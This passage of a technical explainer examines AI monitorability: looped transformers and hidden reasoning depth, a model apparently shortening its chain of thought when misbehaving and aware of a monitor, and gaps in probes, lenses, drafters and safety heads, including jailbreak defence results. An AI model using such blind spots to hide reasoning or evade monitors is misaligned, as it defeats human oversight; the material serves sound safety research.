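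A doubling of depth could explain the gap. In Gould and colleagues' scaling fit, the no-CoT time horizon doubles with each 1.3-fold increase in layers. If Astra were twice as deep as GPT-5.5, its time horizon would be about 6.2 times as long (2^(log 2 / log 1.3)). That would raise GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to about 19, within the 15 to 40 minutes estimated for Astra.

Loops would account for nearly the whole jump if we go by depth, but for none of it if we go by the fit's parameter figure, because a loop adds no parameters. The fit can't separate depth from size, so we can't use it to choose between these answers. The true effect is probably somewhere in between, since running through the same weights again adds sequential steps but no new knowledge.

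Astra's results give better clues, because monitors lost most on tests where a model has something to hide, such as sabotage. If hidden depth were the only cause, monitors should have lost most on problems that had become just easy enough to solve silently, whatever the subject. Astra also shortened its CoT most when it was misbehaving and knew of the monitor. Both results look more like selective writing than a general reduction in the need to write, and OpenAI's study links training to the ability to write selectively.

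However, the abilities to reason without writing and to control the CoT reinforce each other. A model can leave a step out of its CoT only if it doesn't need to write it down, so its capacity for unwritten reasoning limits how much it can hide by controlling its CoT. Looped layers could raise that limit, and training could teach the model to use the extra capacity. In that case, it makes little sense to assign each ability a percentage of the decline in monitorability.

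OpenAI could learn much more than outsiders can. If Astra works with different numbers of loops, OpenAI could run the same weights with one loop, then two, and so on, measuring the model's unwritten reasoning, its control over its CoT and a monitor's recall each time. Any difference would come from the number of loops, apart from the general loss of ability when the model runs fewer loops than it was trained with. No such results appear to be public.

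### Turning the loops up later

An ordinary model's depth is fixed before training begins, and a deeper model requires a slower, more expensive training run. A developer can train a looped model cheaply at a low loop count and raise the count afterwards, perhaps with a little fine-tuning. Huginn rarely ran as many as 64 loops in training but could use 64 effectively afterwards. Greenblatt worried that OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many loops and be limiting the number only for now. The company could then raise it under competitive pressure without building a new model.

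How easy this would be depends on the design. In 2026, Fu and colleagues trained models of 318 million parameters and found that ordinary looped transformers got worse between three and six loops and broke down at nine. A more stable version trained with up to 12 loops, but its performance became unpredictable when it ran more loops than it had trained with. A better way of choosing tokens can also reduce the number of loops a model needs. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) contrasts the final prediction with the weaker one from an earlier loop. With this method, looped models using half the loops matched or beat their usual full-depth scores. Cost and quality alone may therefore keep the number of loops in frontier models low, but nobody outside the companies has tested this at their scale.

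It is also unclear how much extra depth would be dangerous. Joey Yudelson roughly estimated from no-CoT time horizons that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in one set of sabotage tests. By that estimate, doubling the number of layers would be tolerable, but multiplying it by 20 would not. But it is also hard to separate the effects of depth and size in this estimate, and loops may add less than new layers would.

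### Reporting depth and limiting it

In a 2025 paper, Korbak, Pachocki and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and to evaluate and report it. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for AI models has developers file this information with the EU's AI Office. Such a report could reach a regulator even if a company considers its architecture too sensitive to publish.

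Other proposals would make more information public. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose their models' opaque serial depth as a multiple of that of a model whose depth is publicly known. Pachocki made this kind of comparison, but with GPT-4, whose depth is not public. Draganover asks every frontier company to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT horizons, as OpenAI has done.

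OpenAI has gone further and released figures for its own pretraining progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki's argument that perplexity could be used to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and that these benefits would outweigh the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stands. Perplexity also tracks unwritten reasoning, so such figures could give warning of its growth before a company finishes training a reasoning model. However, they would not reflect gains from architecture. Draganover concludes that stopping improvements in perplexity would probably be necessary to stop the growth of unwritten reasoning, but would not be sufficient.

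Nobody seems to have proposed a binding numerical limit on depth. The nearest thing is the threshold of 100,000 serial operations that the researcher Fabien Roger used to define when an AI system still relies primarily on text. By Roger's count, one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so a model of that size could loop 250 times before it exceeded the threshold. By Sheffield and colleagues' rule of thumb, the same pass takes about 8,000 steps, so 250 loops would take 2 million. A limit would therefore have to specify how to count, because companies could otherwise comply with almost any limit by choosing a convenient method.

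A limit on loop count would also have to cover the highest count that a model can use well, since a limit on only the released setting would still allow the count to be turned up. A useful disclosure would state the number of loops in training and in deployment, whether the loops share a KV cache, and the model's results without chain of thought at each setting. Outsiders can't easily collect those results themselves, because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning turned off.

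Limiting depth would not affect a model's control over its CoT. Developers would have to change the training to do that. *Monitorability Is Trainable* presents a method that rewards a model for a CoT that carries information about its output. The reward does not depend on the verdict of a monitor, which the model could learn to fool. The researchers first made three test models harder to monitor, by compressing their CoTs, training them against a monitor or fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. The method then improved monitorability in all three. OpenAI says it is looking for ways to reverse the increase in control in future training runs, and is also investigating monitors that read activations.

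## Do interpretability tools reach the parts that do the work?

Interpretability tools usually read the target model's own layers, and often only one of them. They seldom cover drafters, but this matters only when the target's check of the drafted tokens is relaxed, because a drafter can't steer the text when the check is exact. The gap is more serious for looped models, because standard recording software keeps only the activations from the last loop.

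### What each tool reads

Researchers usually fit probes and sparse autoencoders to the hidden states after one layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a hidden state from a large dictionary of learned features, using only a few at a time, so that a person can examine them one by one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a public set of these autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, each rebuilding the state after one layer. The rebuilt state is never exact, so the paper adds back the difference to keep the model's output unchanged.

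The logit lens needs no fitting because it applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate state. This assumes that the intermediate state has the same format as the final layer's state, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that intermediate layers may organise information very differently.

| Component | Tools that researchers usually apply | Can it steer the text? |
|---|---|---|
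| The target's own layers | Probes, sparse autoencoders, logit lens | Yes |
| Built-in MTP layer, used for drafting | Hardly any | Only if the check is relaxed |
| Separate drafter | Hardly any | Only if the check is relaxed |
| Repeated layers in a looped model | The same as for ordinary layers, but often only on the last loop | Yes |

(A skipped layer leaves nothing to read. A vector that replaces a written reasoning step is an ordinary hidden state, so a probe can read it.)

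### Which gaps matter

The share of parameters that interpretability tools cover is a poor measure of how well they cover the parts that determine the output. The DFlash drafter for Qwen3-8B has about a billion parameters, so tools applied only to the target miss about a ninth of the system's parameters. But with exact checking, the drafter cannot change the probability of any output. Kadadekar's adversarial drafter, which was biased toward harmful answers, had no effect on the target's text at temperature zero.

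A looped model can have the opposite problem. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, so a recorder that keeps only the last loop captures 48 of 192 layer runs, or 25 percent. Huginn makes 68 layer runs with 16 loops, and such a recorder captures eight of them, or about 12 percent. The tools then cover every parameter but miss most of the layer runs, all of which can affect the output. A more useful measure of coverage would be the share of layer runs a tool can read, counting only those that can influence the text.

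When the check on drafted tokens is relaxed, the drafter also helps determine the output. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the loss of security depends on how far the accepted tokens depart from the target model's own distribution and where in the output they appear. Early tokens probably matter most for refusals, because in many models refusal depends on the first few words of the response. If a response starts with "Sure", these models tend to comply with the request.

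A drafter's influence can also be useful. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) use a small model to steer a larger one. They trained the small model to refuse even after a harmful response has begun. It drafts tokens, and the software tracks how many pass the check in each short block of text. The number is high on harmless requests, where both models tend to give helpful answers, and low on harmful ones, where the small model tends to refuse. When the number drops, the software gives the small model's predictions more weight.

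The survival rate is very easy to record, but it indicates danger here only because the small model learned to react differently to harmful requests. With an ordinary drafter, a low rate may just mean that the text is hard to predict.

### Monitoring activations during the check

An activation monitor on the target has to deal with tokens that may never reach the output. In the earlier example, the drafter continues "The weather today is" with "sunny and warm outside", and the target replaces "warm" with "clear". After the checking pass, the monitor should treat each token as follows:

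| Token | Result of the check | What the monitor should do |
|---|---|---|
| sunny, and | Accepted | Score their hidden states |
| warm | Rejected | Discard its hidden states |
| outside | Discarded along with "warm" | Discard its hidden states |
| clear | Chosen as the replacement | Wait for the next pass, which computes its hidden states |

In a typical round with five drafted tokens, the target model processes six positions: the five drafts and the last token of the previous round. If it accepts each draft with a probability of 80 percent, it discards the tokens at an average of 2.3 of those positions. The hidden states there come from tokens that never appear in the output, so a monitor that includes them could raise false alarms.

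Monitors that carry information from one token to the next need more care. Some probes keep the highest score so far, so one rejected token with a high score would leave the alarm on for the rest of the response. The software must either wait for the acceptance test before updating the probe, or save the probe's state and restore it after a rejection. If the drafter proposes a tree of alternatives, the software must also keep a separate state for each branch.

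One advantage of drafting is that an accepted draft token already has hidden states by the time it is accepted, so the monitor can score it before anyone sees it. In ordinary generation, the software can send a token to the user before the model has computed any hidden states for it. With drafting, only the last token of each round still lacks hidden states when the round ends. If that token completes a tool call, the software should run one more pass before it launches the tool.

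None of this affects a probe that reads only the user's prompt, because the prompt contains no drafts. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) built such probes for three models in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, combining information from every token and layer during the pass that reads the prompt. On ToxicChat, a set of real prompts labeled for toxicity, the best probe for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model added 35 million parameters and reached an F1 of 84.5 percent, compared with 82.2 percent for a separate 780-million-parameter classifier. When they trained the probe on a different dataset, its ToxicChat score fell to 72.9 percent, still slightly above the 70.8 percent of WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety model.

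### The drafter as a monitor

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) uses the drafter itself to classify text. The method gives an MTP layer a learned vector, called a soft prompt, in place of the next-token embedding it would normally receive. The soft prompt works somewhat like a question added to the end of the text, such as "Is this request unsafe?", but training finds the vector directly, and it need not correspond to any words.

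The drafter has already stored keys and values for the whole text in its own KV cache, so the soft prompt can attend to all of it without recomputation. The layer's output, a, then goes into a simple classifier:

p(flag) = σ(w · a)

where w is a learned list of weights and σ turns the score into a probability. The method can also use several soft prompts in a row, feeding each output into the next step, just as an MTP layer does when it drafts several tokens.

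Training changes only the soft prompts and w, while the target and the drafter stay frozen. The paper reports about 16,000 to 20,000 trained parameters per task. The smallest version, with one soft prompt, has 8,192 for a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

This method avoids the problem of rejected drafts because the probe runs only after the check and reads only committed text. The software deletes the soft prompt's keys and values afterwards, so they don't affect later drafts.

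Attention lets the probe find a detail anywhere in a long text. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues hid personal information in half of a set of long documents. A small neural network using the average of all the hidden states classified 72 percent of the test documents correctly, while a speculative probe with one soft prompt classified all 100 correctly. MultiMax, a stronger probe that scores each token separately and keeps the highest scores, also classified all 100 correctly.

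The main tests used three Qwen3.5 models with built-in MTP layers and MiniCPM4.1-8B with an EAGLE-3 drafter. The probes had to detect whether a user's instruction contradicts the system prompt, whether a CoT repeats itself pointlessly, whether it explores several approaches or follows one line, and whether a prompt in any of several languages is unsafe. For Qwen3.5-27B, the accuracy was as follows, in percent:

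| Task | Small network on last token | MultiMax | Speculative, 1 soft prompt | Speculative, 5 soft prompts | GPT-5.4-mini, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | 81.7 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| Repetitive CoT | 88.5 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 51.5 |
| Branching CoT | 74.5 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 53.0 |
| Unsafe prompts | 75.0 | 77.8 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 78.1 |

Two separate safety models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, scored 74.5 and 67.3 percent on the unsafe prompts.

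Most of the differences between MultiMax and the speculative probes are too small to matter. The two CoT tests had 200 examples each, so a score near 90 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points. The probes also had an advantage over GPT-5.4-mini and the safety models because they trained on thousands of examples from the same datasets. A test on unfamiliar data is more informative. With Qwen3.5-9B, a speculative probe kept an accuracy of 79 percent on a different set of unsafe prompts, while MultiMax fell from 80.5 to 69.

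Results were weaker for MiniCPM with its EAGLE-3 drafter. On branching CoTs, the speculative probe reached 66.5 percent, compared with 78.5 percent for MultiMax. Each type of drafter came with a different base model, so we can't tell whether the drafter or the base model caused the weaker results.

### Is it really cheaper?

For one reading of a finished text, the paper's formulas imply that a speculative probe with one soft prompt needs less computation than MultiMax. For a text of n tokens and hidden states of d numbers, MultiMax needs about 100 · n · d operations, and the probe needs about d² + n · d. With 10,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, that is about 4.1 billion operations for MultiMax and 58 million for the probe. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the real ratio will differ.

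For continuous monitoring, MultiMax can use less compute than a speculative probe. It can keep its highest scores and process only the new tokens, at about 410,000 operations each, while a speculative probe has to attend to the whole text again at every reading. By the same formulas, the speculative probe uses less compute only if it reads less than about once every 140 tokens. It therefore suits a check at the end of a response or before a tool call better than an alarm that has to stop an agent mid-sentence.

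The method also makes the monitor depend on a component that developers replace to gain speed. When DeepSeek replaced its MTP module with DSpark, any probe on the old module would have needed retraining. The probe runs inside the drafter, but it classifies the target's text and doesn't examine how the drafter chose its proposals. None of the four tasks involves deception or sabotage, so the results provide little evidence about whether a hidden intention could be detected from the drafter's states.

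### A safety check inside the draft check

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec*, add a safety probe to SpecReason, the system of Pan and colleagues in which a small model drafts whole steps of reasoning and a large one rates them. SafeSpec uses the rating pass to check for harm as well:

1. The small model drafts a step.
2. The large model reads the step, followed by the request for a rating. A small two-layer network, the safety head, reads the top-layer state at the last token of the step and gives a safety score between 0 and 1.
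3. If the score is at least 0.4, the usual quality check decides whether to keep the step or have the large model rewrite it.
4. If the score is lower, the software removes the step and inserts a reminder to refuse if the text is harmful. The small model then drafts 20 alternatives, and the software keeps the one with the highest safety score.

The alternatives help because a jailbreak rarely makes a safe answer impossible. If each alternative is safe with probability p, the chance that at least one of K is safe is

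1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at only 5 percent, 20 attempts give a 64 percent chance. The reminder is meant to raise p.

Xu and colleagues tested seven kinds of jailbreak on Qwen3-32B, with a 1.7-billion-parameter drafter. They also used XSTest to measure how often each system refused harmless prompts:

| System | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 65% | 1% | 1.00× |
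| Exact speculative decoding | 65% | 1% | 1.38× |
| SpecReason | 67% | 8% | 2.14× |
| SecDecoding, an earlier defence | 22% | 42% | 0.61× |
| SafeSpec | 7% | 10% | 2.06× |
| SafeSpec, refusing at the first alarm | 1% | 73% | not reported |

The last row shows how noisy the safety head is. If the software simply refuses whenever the score is too low, it refuses almost three-quarters of harmless prompts. Because the head checks every step, even infrequent errors add up. If a response has 20 steps and errors are independent, a false alarm rate of about 6 percent per step is enough. A second attempt corrects most of these errors. But without the reminder, 44 percent of jailbreaks succeeded, so the head and the repeated drafting are much less effective by themselves.

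The table also fits the argument about exact and relaxed checks, since exact speculative decoding left both safety figures unchanged while SpecReason changed them. On a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, SpecReason raised the average success rate of jailbreaks from 51 to 57 percent. The success rate of one attack, which plants misleading reasoning steps, rose from 46 to 74 percent. But another attack became less successful on both models.

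A probe on the large model can catch harmful text drafted by a small model, because the large model processes every drafted step. The probe has no access to the small model's activations, so it can't detect reasoning that the small model didn't write out.

SafeSpec picks the candidate with the highest safety score, so some of the steps it keeps may score well only because the head misjudged them. An operator who later audits the text should therefore use a different monitor. The log should include the steps that SafeSpec removed, since they are the clearest evidence of an attempted attack and don't appear in the final text.

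### Reading a looped model one loop at a time

Looped models need no extra component to draft or check, but they reuse the same layers, and this confuses ordinary tools. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, changed the recording software so that it treats every run of a layer as a separate layer. They then compared Ouro and Huginn with an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B. With the plain logit lens, the most likely token matched the one that the model actually wrote next in the following share of cases:

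| Where the lens reads | Matches |
|---|---|
| Ouro, within a loop | 1–7% |
| Ouro, at the end of a loop | 64–71% |
| Huginn, throughout its loops | 15–25% |
| Huginn, after the closing layers | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, layers 8 to 40 | at most 9% |

Ouro is readable at the end of each loop because its developers trained it to predict the next token there. Huginn had no such training, but its developers varied the number of loops, so the closing layers had to work with states from many depths. This probably explains why Huginn is weakly readable everywhere.

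An earlier study, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), looked for step-by-step reasoning in Huginn by giving it problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and telling it to answer immediately. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should become likely before the answer, 7. Instead, both became likely within the first few loops, and the answer stayed ahead for most of that time. Huginn solved only 19 percent of these problems, so it may have done little step-by-step reasoning for the study to detect.

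Lu and colleagues also found that the right tool depends on the layer. At the last of Huginn's four looped layers, the logit lens gave nonsense such as "unity" and "friendships", but running the same state through the closing layers before decoding it gave digits related to the problem. At the first looped layer, the logit lens gave digits, while the closing layers gave general words such as "answer". A researcher using either method alone would have missed relevant content in at least one of the four layers.

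Wang and Reid used a tool that adjusts for such differences, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in an early state h affects a later state, averages this over many prompts, and uses the result to translate the early state before applying the output matrix W:

J = average of ∂h_later / ∂h

scores = W · J · h

Intermediate concepts that were not in the prompt appeared in the loops of both Ouro and Huginn. When Ouro was asked about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", words such as "footwear" appeared in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. When Huginn was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" appeared by the second or third loop and remained through the last of its 16 loops.

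A monitor that reads only the last loop could miss ideas that appear in earlier loops and then fade. In a similar question about the currency before 2002, the wrong answer "euro" was most prominent in Ouro's second loop and then faded, while "Italy" became stronger. An agent might likewise consider a harmful action in an early loop and reject it later, although nobody has tested this.

Fitting tools to every loop may take little extra work, because the loops work in similar ways. In Huginn, Jacobian lenses fitted to different loops were nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.9991) when each was the same distance from the state it predicted. The lenses were less similar in Ouro. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that in many looped models each layer settles towards a fixed state that it returns to on every loop. This also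 suggests that a tool fitted to one late loop may work on the next.

But an operator who raises the number of loops should retest the probes. *Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) reports that more loops bring a model's output closer to what its hidden states encode, though partly because the hidden states themselves get worse.

The Jacobian lens has two weaknesses that matter for monitoring. First, it is reliable only over short distances. A lens aimed at Ouro's final state showed mostly punctuation in the first three loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful concepts from the second loop on. Second, it can't detect information that has no effect on the next token. When Wang and Reid asked the models to keep a concept in mind, the lens showed no trace of it, but the concept may still have been present. A plan that an agent is saving for later could be invisible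 for the same reason.

### Putting hidden states into words

The lenses return single tokens, whereas some newer tools write sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced one that uses two language models. The first reads a hidden state h and writes a short description z. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains the writer on Qwen3-8B with the reward

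R = −|h − r(z)|²

where r(z) is the reconstruction, so a description earns more if it preserves more of the state. This doesn't guarantee that the description is true, because the two models could come to use words in ways that help the reconstruction but mislead a person.

Another tool, from Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, answers questions about a hidden state. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a lightly fine-tuned copy of the monitored model, trained on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden system prompt contains. The software adds the hidden state to the copy's activations after the second layer, and the copy answers in text.

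No published test applies either tool to a looped model. The standard version for Qwen3-8B reads one token position at layer 24, so even in an ordinary model it covers a small part of the computation. In a looped model, researchers would have to choose which loops to train on. For an activation oracle, they would also have to choose which loop to insert the state in, because the second layer may run several times. The similarity between loops suggests that one tool could work for several of them, but Lu and colleagues' results suggest that Huginn would need different training for different layers within the loop.

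### What an eavesdropper can learn

Drafting can also reveal information to outsiders. When a server streams a response, it may send all the tokens from one round together. Someone watching the encrypted connection can't read the tokens but can see the size of each packet, and so estimate how many drafted tokens the target accepted. Predictable text produces longer runs of accepted tokens, so different responses produce different patterns of packet sizes.

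*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) found that patterns in how text arrives could be used to identify prompts and responses with more than 50 percent accuracy, even after the server had padded every token to the same length. Exact checking preserves the text's probabilities but doesn't hide these patterns. A server could hide them by sending packets of a fixed size at regular intervals, which would delay the text slightly. An operator who already holds text back until a monitor has processed it could do this with little extra delay.
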